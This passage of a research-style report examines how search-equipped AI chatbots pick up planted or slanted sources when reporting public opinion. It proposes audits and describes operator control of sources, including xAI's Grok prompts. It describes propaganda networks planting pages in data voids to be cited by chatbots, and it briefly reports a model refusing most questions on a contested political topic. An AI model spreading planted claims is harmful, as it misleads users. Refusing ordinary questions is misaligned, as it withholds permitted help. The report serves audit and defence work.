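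Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, proposed data voids as a different explanation. These are topics with so few reliable pages that a search returns whatever there is. The researchers put 13 prompts based on Kremlin-linked claims to four chatbots, four times in each of two countries, and got 416 responses. Only 5% supported the false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. The researchers also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts and for counting claims that a chatbot had flagged as disinformation together with claims it had repeated.

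The main evidence for the data void explanation is which prompts led to citations:

| Type of prompt | Responses | Responses citing Pravda sites |
|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
| Specific claims taken from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 |
| Obscure claims found only in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |

Alyukov and colleagues argue that if publishing in volume had worked, Pravda sites would have appeared for all kinds of prompts. The sites appeared only where mainstream outlets had published little. This is reasonable evidence against the idea that publishing in volume can displace good coverage, but the study was small and used only three widely debunked claims, each repeated 32 times on a single day.

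Missing coverage explains why a system retrieved Pravda stories for obscure claims, but it doesn't rule out planting, since somebody had to write those stories. Riddle likewise sees no contradiction between the two sets of findings, and Lawfare argues that some cases are accidental and others deliberate. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, confirmed that missing coverage and planting can combine. Pages they had planted on thinly covered topics appeared in 31% of chatbots' responses, and only about a quarter of the responses that used or cited them included a warning.

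The intent behind a planted story is often impossible to establish. On 20 October 2026, a fake video accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate nominee in Texas, of misconduct. Researchers linked it to a Russian group called Storm-1516. Nearly a day later, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI Overview were repeating the false claim. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* says it isn't clear whether the group was targeting chatbots or benefited by accident. In either case, few outlets had yet published a rebuttal, so there was little reporting to contradict the claim.

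An AI system can also lack good sources on a topic that people can easily find covered elsewhere. Siskind reports that Claude cited Pravda when asked for the latest casualty figures in Ukraine, a heavily reported subject, although no Pravda site appeared in the first 100 Google results for the same question. Claude uses a different search service, which may have ranked pages differently or lacked access to the better ones. Either problem would create something like a data void for that system alone.

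The explanations call for different remedies. Blocking the Pravda network wouldn't stop the next network, and commissioning more journalism wouldn't keep ChatGPT from using a site that Google had already removed. An operator can't create local newspapers, but it can instruct a system to state when it found only one or two sources. This notice is probably needed more for questions about public opinion than for questions of fact, since most towns have no polls on most subjects.

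### Checking a site before using it

A system or its operator can check who owns a site, how old it is, what else it publishes and whether independent sources agree. Each check would have caught some of the sites above but would also exclude sources worth keeping.

**Ownership.** Looking up the owners exposes both Alaska sites. Nobody has identified the owner of the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, so a site that hides its owner should count as suspect too. But that rule would exclude exiled or underground journalists who conceal their names for safety. A rule against partisan owners would exclude openly partisan outlets with real reporters, and people disagree about which outlets fit that description. The Center for Health Journalism's *The liberal versions of the pink slime press* quotes NewsGuard's co-chief executive calling the progressive Courier sites "the real bad actor". NewsGuard had marked most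 of them down for not disclosing their partisan perspective and for lacking financial transparency.

Requiring sites to be at least a year old would have excluded the *Beacon* and its sister sites, which were five weeks old when NPR tested them. It would also exclude every new local paper, including those founded to replace one that closed. An old web address proves little, since its owner can sell it to someone else.

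Checking whether an outlet covers a range of subjects rules out the *Beacon* immediately, with its 16 stories about one man. But partisan sites can pass this check easily. Axios' *Democrats' swing-state local news ploy* (2022) found at least 51 sites that mixed partisan articles with short items about local sports teams and attractions. The check also rules out a hospice journal or a disability charity's newsletter because it covers only one subject, though either may be among the best sources on assisted dying. Looking for named reporters helps only a little, because *The Economist* also omits bylines. In a study reported by CJR, missing bylines put some readers on guard, while others trusted sites for their clean design.

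Other sources that did their own reporting can often confirm a true claim. Thirty-seven sites with one operator count as one source, as do fifty articles copied from one press release. Requiring this confirmation would have stopped the Talarico story, which no independent outlet had confirmed. It would also delay every genuine scoop and permanently exclude much local news in places with a single reporter.

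A check for planted sites can easily exclude more genuine sites than planted ones. Suppose that 10 of 100 sites are planted, and that a check catches nine of them but also flags nine of the 90 genuine ones. Half of the sites it excludes are then genuine. If the system excluded only sites that failed two such checks, and the checks were independent, it would exclude about eight planted sites and one genuine one. In practice the checks are not independent, because a new one-person newsroom in a small town is likely to fail on age, breadth and agreement together. Somebody who knows the area should review such cases before the operator blocks them.

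Labeling most other doubtful sites is better than excluding them. A system asked about McCann's views on affordability could use the *Beacon* as a lead, check its claims against McCann's own website and voting record, and describe it as a promotional site with an unknown owner. It shouldn't use the *Beacon*'s 16 articles as evidence of how many people in Kalamazoo agree with McCann.

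## Testing what a deployed system retrieves and how it changes the answer

Even with sensible rules for choosing polls and news outlets, an operator may not know which sources the deployed system retrieves or how it uses them. The search provider may rank a campaign group's article above the pollster's own report, or the model may receive both and use only one in its answer. Finding out requires an audit of the deployed system. Several large audits published in 2025 and 2026 measured which sources AI systems cite and how accurate their answers are. None of those described here measured how much a system's account of public opinion would change if its sources changed.

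### Fixing the questions and repeating them

An auditor should write the questions before seeing any answers, just as an operator should set an inclusion rule before seeing any polls. Each question needs several wordings. For assisted dying, one version might use "assisted dying", another "assisted suicide", and a third might contain a false premise, such as "Why do most Britons oppose assisted dying?"

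A false premise in a question can make chatbots much less accurate. Suzgun and colleagues tested six chatbots on same-day BBC news and altered some of the questions so that they assumed something untrue. Models that had answered 88% to 96% of the ordinary questions correctly answered only 19% to 70% of the altered ones correctly. The most vulnerable model accepted the invented fact 64% of the time.

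Another useful test is to give a system opposite framings of the same issue. *Introducing NewsBench*, the American startup Forum AI's account of its 2026 audit, gives an example using the statements "voter ID laws protect democracy" and "voter ID laws threaten democracy". ChatGPT agreed with whichever statement it received. Grok took the right-wing position both times, and Claude and Gemini discussed both statements without taking a side.

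Question format also affects measured accuracy. Suzgun and colleagues mostly used multiple-choice questions, which are easy to score. When they asked one day's questions with and without answer options, accuracy fell from 87% with options to about 71% without them. People don't normally give a chatbot five levels of public support to choose from, so an audit of answers about public opinion should use open questions.

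The auditor then has to hold everything else constant, using accounts with no history, in the same location, on the ordinary consumer product, because the developer version may search differently. All the systems should receive each question at the same time, since a poll published between runs could otherwise be available to only some of them. If the audit covers several languages, native speakers should check that the translated questions mean the same thing.

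A system can answer the same question differently on different occasions, so the auditor needs repeats. But repeated answers to one question tend to resemble each other, which makes new questions more informative. With $k$ questions, $m$ repeats of each and a correlation of $\rho$ between answers to the same question, the answers are worth about as much as

$$\frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Suppose the auditor can afford 500 answers and the correlation is 0.5. Asking 20 questions 25 times each gives the equivalent of 38 independent answers, while asking 100 questions five times each gives the equivalent of 167.

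### Why citations understate what a system read

A system can take its framing from a campaign group's article but cite only the pollster. An auditor who checks only the citations would then miss the article's influence on the answer.

In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied about 14,000 answers that search-equipped models gave to real users in March and April 2025. They measured the attribution gap, which they define as the number of relevant pages a system visited minus the number it cited. For Perplexity's Sonar models, the median answer drew on ten sites and cited five.

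OpenAI's GPT-4o models appeared to have almost no gap between sites visited and sites cited, with a median of two for each. Strauss and colleagues doubt this result because 7% of the models' citations were missing from the models' search logs. Either OpenAI had trimmed the logs or the models sometimes cited addresses from memory. A log can therefore understate what a system read, just as citations can.

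Even with search switched on, the logs recorded no page visits for 34% of Gemini's answers and 24% of GPT-4o's. An auditor who analysed only answers with citations would miss these answers, which are probably the most likely to give an outdated figure for public opinion.

A useful log contains the queries the model wrote, the pages the search returned, the pages the model opened, the pages it cited and the full answer. Operators can usually get most of this. Outsiders often see only the answer and its citations, and even the citations can be hard to trace. Suzgun and colleagues found that Gemini's citations were redirect links, which their software couldn't trace to the original pages.

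| What to record | How to score it | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | Share of answers with a search for polls; use of each side's vocabulary | Other wordings of the question |
| Pages found | Share of recent polls that appear; mix of languages; share of campaign material | A pollster's archive, or the database behind a polling average |
| Pages cited | Concentration; slant; whether each page supports the claim | The pages found, or an ordinary search for the same words |
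| Answer | Stated level of support; warnings about uncertainty | A good survey that asked the same question |

To score individual citations, *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) first checks whether the link opens, then uses a language model to judge whether the page covers the subject of the claim. A page about assisted dying could pass both checks without containing the figure in the answer. The auditor also needs to find that figure on the page and confirm that the question and date match.

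### Concentration and slant in the citations

Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, examined 366,087 citations by 12 models from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google. The citations came from a website where people put their own questions to two models and choose the better answer. Only 9% of the citations went to news outlets and 10% went to social media, so an audit that looked only at news would miss most of what these systems cited.

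Yang measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. If a system gives $N$ citations to $U$ outlets, and outlet $i$ receives $x_i$ of them, the coefficient adds up the differences between all pairs of outlets and divides the total by $UN$:

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i<j} |x_i - x_j|}{UN}.$$

It is 0 when every outlet receives the same number of citations and close to 1 when one outlet out of many receives nearly all of them.

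Yang measured outlets' slant with the audience-based DomainDemo scores, which run from −1 (shared mostly by Democrats) to +1 (shared mostly by Republicans). Yang classified outlets below −0.33 as left-leaning and those above 0.33 as right-leaning.

| Provider | Gini coefficient | Top 20 outlets' share of news citations | Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.83 | 67.3% | 14.5% | 0.3% |
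| Perplexity | 0.77 | 28.5% | 23.6% | 1.2% |
| Google | 0.69 | 31.9% | 26.3% | 0.8% |

OpenAI's models relied heavily on a few outlets, with 22.8% of their news citations going to Reuters alone. It is less clear whether Perplexity or Google concentrated its citations more. Perplexity had a higher Gini coefficient, but its top 20 outlets had a smaller share of its citations. This is because Perplexity cited 1,430 different outlets, many only once or twice, while Google cited 881.

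For example, a system that cites three outlets five times each has a coefficient of 0. If it adds five more outlets and cites each once, the coefficient rises to 0.375, although its sources have become more varied. Reporting the top outlets' share as well is safer.

Right-leaning outlets were almost absent from all three providers' citations, but "left-leaning" is a doubtful label for some of the rest. It covers *El País*, *Le Monde*, the Russian site rbc.ru and the Chinese portal Sina, perhaps because Americans who share foreign news tend to be Democrats. CNN, *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* all count as centre, which many conservatives would dispute. The scores are good enough to show that *Fox News*-style outlets rarely appear, but not to measure how far the whole mix is from the public's views.

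Yang's percentages also need to be compared with what an ordinary search would have returned to show how much of the tilt the AI systems added. Yang describes a study by Jaidka and Furniturewala in which an AI search tool leaned slightly less to the left than Google News did. If that is typical, much of the tilt comes from the search results or the supply of news. Yang's data can't separate these causes because they contain only the finished answers.

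Models from the same company cited similar outlets. Yang compared them using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two models divide their citations among outlets in the same proportions and 0 when they have no outlet in common. Similarity was between 0.82 and 0.99 for models from the same company, and between 0.11 and 0.58 for models from different companies. A second model from the same company is therefore a poor check on the first model's choice of outlets.

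In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news and the user picked a winner, neither the political slant nor the quality of the outlets had a statistically significant association with the choice. There were so few right-leaning citations that a preference for them would have been very hard to detect. Still, the result suggests that an operator who tunes a system on user ratings is unlikely to learn from them that its news sources are slanted.

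### How much sources differ between systems

Yang's data were over a year old by the 2026 midterms. For *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five AI models the same open-ended question about each of the 35 Senate races every day from 17 October to 3 November. They recorded more than 15,750 answers, about five per model per race per day, and traced each one from the model's search queries to the pages it cited.

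Most pairs of models shared less than 10% of their sources when answering the same question on the same day. Two answers with five sources each would exceed 10% if they shared one. The content probably overlapped more than the web addresses did, because Claude's most-cited news site was Yahoo, which aggregates other outlets' stories, and GPT's was AP News, a news agency whose reports appear on many sites.

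The models already differed in what they searched for. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%. GPT and Gemini concentrated on the candidates' positions and hardly ever searched for polls. Skipping the polls wasn't a mistake, because the question didn't specify what a voter needed to know. Still, a system that rarely searches for polls might answer a loosely worded question about public opinion without looking for one.

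Some models also cited Kalshi, the prediction market, more often than any site that averages polls. That could be reasonable in an answer about who is likely to win, but not in one about how many people support a candidate.

The language of a question can also change which sources a chatbot retrieves. In Suzgun and colleagues' test, the chatbots relied on English pages for questions in Hindi and did worse on Hindi questions than on those in any other language. The researchers had three language models sort all 1,497 errors by cause. In 38.8% of cases the chatbot had found no adequate page, and in another 32.7% it had found a page on the right subject with different details. Only 3.3% came from misreading a correct source. All three models agreed on just over half of the errors, so the shares are approximate, but retrieval was clearly the main problem.

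When systems answer questions about public opinion, accurately reporting a poll on a different question is likely to be a common error. For example, a system could look for support for the assisted dying bill, find a poll on legalisation in principle, and report that figure instead.

Suzgun and colleagues also switched web search off, and accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. Guessing among five options would have given 20%, so the models could answer many questions from memory or inference. An auditor needs a comparison like this to know how much retrieval contributes.

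How often a model cited a page did not reliably indicate how accurate it was. GPT-5 cited a page in 97.8% of its answers but ranked fifth out of six for accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited one in only 84.7% and ranked third.

### What NewsBench counted as a failure

In its NewsBench audit, Forum AI put 3,136 prompts to four chatbots and reported that 90% of the answers about the midterm elections were materially flawed. *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by The Star, reports that nearly 36% of election answers had at least one factual error.

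An answer failed if it had a factual error, a clear partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet. So about 54% of the election answers must have failed even though Forum AI detected no factual error in them. These flaws differ a good deal in importance. Claude cited the Chinese tabloid *Global Times* on what form of government the United States has, which is hard to defend, but citing the same newspaper for China's official position would also have counted as a failure.

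Combining several checks also produces more false alarms. If three independent checks each wrongly failed 10% of sound answers, 27% of sound answers would fail at least one check ($1-0.9^3$). Forum AI graded the answers with AI judges, which it had adjusted until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time. That is respectable agreement on such contested judgments, but it leaves room for false alarms. Anthropic responded by asking to review the underlying data.

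The separate results are more useful than the 90% figure. ChatGPT had the lowest share of answers with factual errors, about 9%, but it cited state-controlled outlets in 51% of its foreign policy answers. Claude had the best average source quality, but 41% of its answers contained an error, so a system can evidently choose good sources and still get facts wrong.

When asked about liberals' views of gun regulations, Claude and Grok both cited Ammo.com, an online ammunition seller whose blog is called the "Resistance Library". Better answers relied on Pew, Gallup and other research organisations. An audit of an opinion feed could record whether each claim about what people think rests on a poll.

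### Holding the question fixed and swapping the sources

In all of these audits, the researchers observed a system's normal sources and its answers. Suppose a system with mostly left-leaning sources overstates support for a left-wing policy. The sources may have caused the error, or the model might have given the same figure with other sources. To find out, an auditor would need to keep the question, model and date the same, change the sources, and measure how much the stated level of public support changes. No published audit appears to have done this.

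The closest existing test measures how supplied arguments change models' own positions. *MillStone* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) tested nine models with neutrally worded questions on 107 contentious issues. The models received either no arguments or arguments by authoritative human writers, which were all for one side, evenly balanced, or three to one in favor of one side. The arguments easily moved the models on many issues, but on others even one-sided arguments had no effect. In one case, arguments against a TikTok ban moved a small Llama model 12.2% towards supporting it.

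A model's own position is distinct from its estimate of public opinion, and either could change without the other. Still, MillStone suggests, by inference, that persuasive articles in the feed could shift the behaviour of a system that adjusts its conduct to public opinion, even if the polls stayed the same.

Giving a model articles from across the political spectrum doesn't guarantee a balanced answer. In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave models a left-leaning, a centre and a right-leaning article for each of 1,907 questions. They checked which facts reached the answer, especially accurate facts that one article used to sway readers. The models repeated more of these facts from some political sides than from others. Newer and larger models were no less biased, and methods meant to reduce the bias worked largely by making answers shorter. Since people agreed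 only moderately about which facts were biased, small differences between models mean little.

The outlet name on an article can matter as much as its content. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that switching the outlet names on news stories noticeably changed which stories models selected. Most of the models, though not all, favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) reports the same effect for shopping, accommodation and academic papers, after balancing the position of each item. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that when two sources contradicted each other, models favoured governments over newspapers and newspapers over individuals. A model might therefore give too much weight to a minister's claim that the public wants a bill when a newspaper's report of a poll contradicts it.

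AI systems may change their answers too little when given new evidence. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) asked models for the probability of a future event, then asked again with a relevant news item. It compared the change with that of forecasters on the website Metaculus, using 1,613 pairs of questions and news items. The models' forecasts often moved in the right direction but by much too little. These were small open models, with up to eight billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in the systems people use in late 2026.

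*HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could answer from current documents when outdated ones were also present. Performance dropped by at least 20%, even though each document carried a date and the instructions told the model to prioritise the latest information. Having only outdated documents was worse than having no relevant ones, because the models gave confident wrong answers instead of admitting that they didn't know. The models date from 2024, but opinion feeds routinely mix old and current documents, and a ten-year-old poll may be easier to find than last month's.

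There is also some direct evidence that search doesn't necessarily correct a wrong estimate of public opinion. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) compared models' figures for the 2024 presidential candidates with five polls from established organisations. All nine model configurations that the researchers could assess overestimated how many people viewed Kamala Harris favourably, typically by 10 to 15 points. Versions with internet access weren't consistently better. However, the researchers asked the models to predict an exit poll rather than report current polls, and the models are now old.

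Models changed their answers easily in MillStone and too little in the forecasting experiment, but the two involved different evidence. A model could be swayed by well-written arguments and still give too little weight to a new number. If so, the slant of news articles would change its estimate of public support when it shouldn't, and a new poll wouldn't change it enough. A source-swapping test should measure both effects.

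### A small test with a pass mark

Suppose two recent polls put support for a policy at 62%. The auditor makes private copies of the pollsters' reports and changes the figure in the copies to 72%. The auditor also collects five articles in favour of the policy and five against it, and removes any polling figures from them. The system then answers the same question using only each combination of poll reports and articles in turn. The altered reports must stay off the open web, because publishing them would plant false polling figures there. The answers in this table are invented.

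| | Articles in favour | Articles against |
|---|---|---|
| Polls at 62% | 64% | 57% |
| Polls at 72% | 70% | 63% |

The articles contain no evidence of how many people support the policy, so they shouldn't affect the estimate. Here, switching from opposing to supportive articles raises it by

$$\frac{(64-57)+(70-63)}{2} = 7 \text{ points}.$$

The polls differ by 10 points, so the estimate should change by about 10 when the polls change. It changes by only

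$$\frac{(70-64)+(63-57)}{2} = 6 \text{ points}.$$

This system gives the articles too much influence and the polls too little.

One question can't establish a general pattern, so the auditor might use 40 questions on different subjects. Four combinations and five runs of each would require 800 answers. Suppose the effect of the articles averages 1 point, with a standard deviation of 6 points between questions. The 95% range for the average is

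$$1 \pm 1.96 \times \frac{6}{\sqrt{40}} = 1 \pm 1.9,$$

or from −0.9 to 2.9 points.

A reasonable pass mark is that the whole range must lie within 3 points of zero, about the margin of error of a poll of 1,000 people. This result would pass, but an average of 2 points would fail because the range would extend to 3.9. Passing any system whose movement is "not statistically significant" would be a mistake, because almost any system would then pass a test with very few questions. For the effect of the polls, the same tolerance requires the whole range to lie between 7 and 13 points.

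The auditor can run two more checks with the same documents. Switching the outlets' names without changing the text would show whether the names affect the estimate, and adding a clearly dated poll from ten years ago would show whether old evidence affects it. After either change, the estimate of current support should stay within the same 3 points.

A system could pass all of this and still be wrong about the public, because its real sources might be poor. The last part of the test therefore uses the unaltered feed and compares the system's answers with a survey that put the same question to a probability sample of the target population at about the same time. The survey must not be in the feed, or the system could pass by copying it. An auditor could commission a new survey, or obtain a pollster's results before they are published.

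Let $a$ be the support that the system states, $b$ the survey's figure and $f$ the average of the relevant polls in the feed. The error then has two parts:

$$a - b = (a - f) + (f - b).$$

If the survey finds 65%, the polls in the feed average 68% and the system states 72%, the total error is 7 points, of which 3 come from the choice of polls and 4 from the model's handling of the feed. An operator can reduce the first part by changing the sources, but reducing the second requires different instructions, a different model, or a program that calculates the average and passes it to the model.

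The auditor could require the feed's polls to differ from the survey by no more than 4 points on average across the 40 questions, ignoring the direction of each error. That allows for sampling error and for a shared polling error like the one in 2026. The system's answers should be no more than 1 point further from the survey than the polls are. These limits are judgments, and a system that changes its behavior when support passes 50% would need stricter limits for questions where support is close to 50%. If the feed contains no relevant poll, the correct answer is that no figure is available, and the auditor should score those questions separately.

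The auditor should also count refusals and answers that give no figure under each set of sources. When given no arguments, Claude Opus 4 refused 68.9% of MillStone's questions about sanctuary cities, and supplying arguments of any kind drastically reduced its refusals. If a system gives figures only when it has supportive articles, comparing the figures alone will miss the articles' effect on whether it answers, which is the same problem that nonresponse causes in a poll.

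For a system that adjusts its own conduct, the auditor could run the same swaps and measure the conduct instead, for example by counting the cautions in its answers about assisted dying. Swapping the articles should not change the conduct, and swapping the polls should change it only in the ways the operator has said it will.

A passing result applies only to the version tested. Lai and colleagues found that the political side whose facts were repeated most often changed from one generation of models to the next, so an operator who corrects for an older model's tilt could make a newer model's tilt worse. The auditor should repeat the test whenever the operator changes the model, the search provider or the list of permitted sources.

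## Deciding who controls the sources and limiting that power

An operator can tilt a system's account of public opinion without altering a poll, planting an article or telling the model to lie. Choosing among sound polls is enough. Suppose ten pollsters ask the adults of one country about the same policy and find support of 44, 46, 47, 48, 49, 51, 52, 53, 54 and 56%. Three rules for including polls give three different pictures:

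| Rule | Polls included | Average support |
|---|---|---|
| Every poll with a published method | All ten | 50% |
| Only polls that offered a "don't know" option | 44, 46, 47, 48 | 46.25% |
| Only polls that explained the policy before asking about it | 52, 53, 54, 56 | 53.75% |

Both narrower rules are easy to defend. People with no view may make one up if a poll has no "don't know" option, as Converse feared. Without an explanation, respondents may be judging something other than the policy, as the Nuffield Council's survey on the meaning of "assisted dying" suggests. Yet the policy has minority support under one rule and majority support under the other. Picking four of the ten polls at random would typically move the average by about 1.5 points, while each of these rules moves it by 3.75.

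Checking citations wouldn't catch the tilt, because every figure is genuine. Setting the rule before seeing any results is also only a limited safeguard. House effects can persist for years, so someone who knows the industry can often predict which firms a rule will exclude and which way the average will move. It is better to calculate the average under every rule a reasonable person might propose and report the range, which in this example is 46% to 54%.

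### The settings an operator can use

The system prompt is the most flexible setting. One sentence, such as "prefer official sources on public policy", can change what the model searches for on thousands of questions, and an employee can add or delete it in a minute.

Domain filters are cruder. Anthropic's search tool lets a developer supply a list of permitted sites or a list of blocked ones, but not both in the same request. An organisation's administrator can also set limits that its developers may tighten but not loosen. In late 2025 OpenAI's tool accepted up to 100 permitted sites and xAI's accepted up to five. A list of permitted sites gives an operator much more power than a list of blocked ones because it excludes every outlet not on the list, including those nobody considered. Blocking removes only named outlets, and outsiders may notice if a famous one is missing.

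An operator that runs its own document collection also controls how the documents are ranked. If the model reads only the first four of ten polls, ranking polls from the best-known firms first has the same effect as excluding the other six.

When public opinion changes, it matters how soon the operator updates its polls. Suppose an operator updates its poll archive every January and July, and support for a policy falls from 54% to 47% in August. The system will report a majority until January, and an operator who prefers the old figure has no reason to update it sooner.

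Contracts can lock in a system's sources for years. Data from a connector to one pollster includes that firm's house effect, and a licence may determine whether the system can read a news outlet.

All these settings have ordinary uses, such as saving money or keeping out fabricated stories, so an outsider who finds a bias usually can't tell whether anyone intended it.

### Grok and its owner

The best-documented case is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users discovered an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation, and xAI withdrew it. Fortune (2025) quoted xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin blaming an employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone.

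In July xAI gave Grok a broader instruction, to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". Musk had been accusing Grok of "parroting legacy media", according to PolitiFact. Two months earlier, xAI had only warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media (Fortune, 2025). The new instruction has some basis, since opinion columns do have a slant, and in the same passage xAI asked for sources representing all sides of a controversy. But politicians, companies and people who post on X, which Musk also owns, have subjective viewpoints too, and the passage included no such warning about them.

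Grok 4 came out days later and searched for Musk's views when asked about Israel and Palestine, which its instructions didn't explain. When the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked about the topic, 54 of the 64 citations in Grok's answer concerned Musk's views, as MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports. In *Grok*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes asking for a one-word answer on which side it supported. Grok searched the web for Musk's stance and X for his posts, then answered "Israel". For another user, it looked up its own past statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, rather than whom "you" support, Grok ran five searches and set out both sides' arguments in a table.

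Willison found nothing about Musk in the system prompt. Willison thought the most likely explanation was that the model could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner, so it looked up Musk's opinion when asked for its own. xAI soon gave much the same account. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), the company said on 13 July that this was the wrong policy for a truth-seeking AI and that it was working on a fix to the model itself. By 15 July it had also told Grok that its answers should come from its own analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI".

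If this account is right, nobody at xAI decided to use Musk's posts as a source of opinions. Even an operator that doesn't want to promote its owner's views would need to test whether its model searches for them.

xAI's deliberate attempts to change Grok's politics have had mixed results. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes how Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to fix the answer by morning, and the next day's version named low birth rates. The think tank also cites a *New York Times* test in which Grok's answers moved to the right on more than half of the questions between May and July 2025. But in Brookings' own tests, Grok had moved right on one political quiz and came out as an "establishment liberal" on another. Americans who rated the major models released by late summer judged Grok's answers to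 contentious political questions the most left-wing of all, according to Free Systems' *AI’s Political Architecture*. An owner can evidently change a particular answer overnight, but changing a model's general outlook is harder.

Grok's more recent choice of sources is also hard to explain by its owner's preferences alone. Miyazaki and Thompson were surprised to find, in their audit of the 2026 Senate races, that Grok relied on *The New York Times* more than on any other news outlet. Reuters Institute's *Grok’s responses to questions on the German elections were mostly accurate* found that Grok also drew heavily on media sources in early 2025. Legacy outlets still appear in Grok's searches despite Musk's complaints about them, perhaps because they publish so much of the detailed reporting.

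The research group Convovo found a stronger partisan pattern when it forced models to choose. On 21 October 2026, it asked the developer versions of Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, with search switched on, whom to vote for in 479 congressional and governors' races. It asked about each race three times and told the models not to evade the question. 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？* ("Does AI have party leanings too?"), reports that among answers naming a major-party candidate, Grok picked the Republican in 952 of 1,038 (92%) and GPT picked the Democrat in 1,082 of 1,111 (97%). The shares fall to 66% and 75% when all 1,437 answers from each model are counted, including refusals. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) adds that Grok often cited conservative sources, while GPT relied on Wikipedia and outlets with OpenAI content partnerships.

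When Convovo switched search off and supplied the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused to choose in 441 of the 479 races. This doesn't show that the sources determined the choices, because the test changed two things at once and a refusal doesn't reveal whom the model would have picked. Each request to Grok also contained about 1,240 tokens (pieces of words) that the researchers hadn't written and couldn't read or remove. The consumer versions of both chatbots refused the question, so the figures don't describe what ordinary users see.

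### Governments and permitted sources

Governments can pressure operators over their choice of sources, or choose the sources themselves. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Brookings notes that the order defines ideological bias broadly enough to include concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Pollsters ask about these subjects, and a system that reports public opinion on them has to use the terms.

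A supplier worried about losing a contract might drop sources that officials are likely to call ideological, even though the order doesn't ban any outlet or pollster. The order also makes a supplier pay for removing its system if an agency ends the contract over a breach.

In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to write the neutrality requirements into their contracts, obtain documentation about the models, and give staff a way to report answers that break the rules. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. These rules apply only to what the government buys, though a company may well prefer to maintain one version for both the government and the public.

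There is little evidence so far that such pressure has changed public chatbots. Brookings tested seven in 2025, before the guidance came out, and found no meaningful move to the right among the mainstream ones except Grok. Political quizzes are a crude measure, though, and could miss a change in which outlets a system retrieves. The order also allows suppliers to show compliance by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations, which could help outsiders detect a tilt in any direction.

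China's government has gone much further by deciding which news sources others may use. In October 2021 its internet regulator published a list of 1,358 outlets whose news other websites could republish. The regulator had dropped Caixin, a business publication known for its investigations, from the list. Since 2023 Chinese rules have also required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". An AI system that drew its news only from the permitted list would greatly overstate how much Chinese people agree, and its operator couldn't correct this by balancing the outlets on the list.

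### Whether control of the feed is power over values

A tilted feed can mislead people about what others think. The more serious worry is that it could change what they think themselves. The argument has four premises:

1. A few AI systems serve a large number of people.
2. Users rarely check the sources.
3. Learning that most people hold a view leads some others to adopt it.
4. Later polls record the new converts, so the feed's claim becomes partly true.

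If all four hold, whoever controls the feed has some power over a society's values.

A simple model shows how the premises combine. Suppose a system always overstates support for a policy by $b$ points. Each month this moves actual support up by $kb$, where $k$ is the share of people who see the figure, times the share who accept it, times the fraction of the gap by which those people move. Their own experience and other sources pull opinion back by a fraction $r$ of its distance, $d$, from where it would otherwise be. Opinion stops moving when the two forces balance:

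$$kb = rd, \quad \text{so} \quad d = \frac{kb}{r}.$$

The ten polls had a tilt of 3.75 points. If 40% of adults see the figure, 90% of those accept it, and they close 5% of the gap, then $k = 0.4 \times 0.9 \times 0.05 = 0.018$, and support rises by about 0.07 points in the first month. If people's views recover by 5% a month, support ends up 1.35 points higher than it would have been. If they recover by only 1% a month, the increase is 6.75 points, which is more than the original tilt. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that a feed would have far more influence on a new issue than on one that people have argued about for years.

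**How many people the systems reach.** Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that between 8% and 40% of US adults have used AI for election information, depending on the survey's wording. It also cites a 2025 survey that found 65% of Americans at least sometimes see AI summaries in search results. The systems therefore reach many people, though most of them won't have asked about public opinion.

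Users also don't all receive the same answer. The project had 160 ChatGPT users in five states ask election questions from their own accounts just before the midterms, twice with the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. With memory on, answers moved very slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations, and the researchers found no substantial difference in the sources. Personalisation on this scale wouldn't protect users from a slanted feed.

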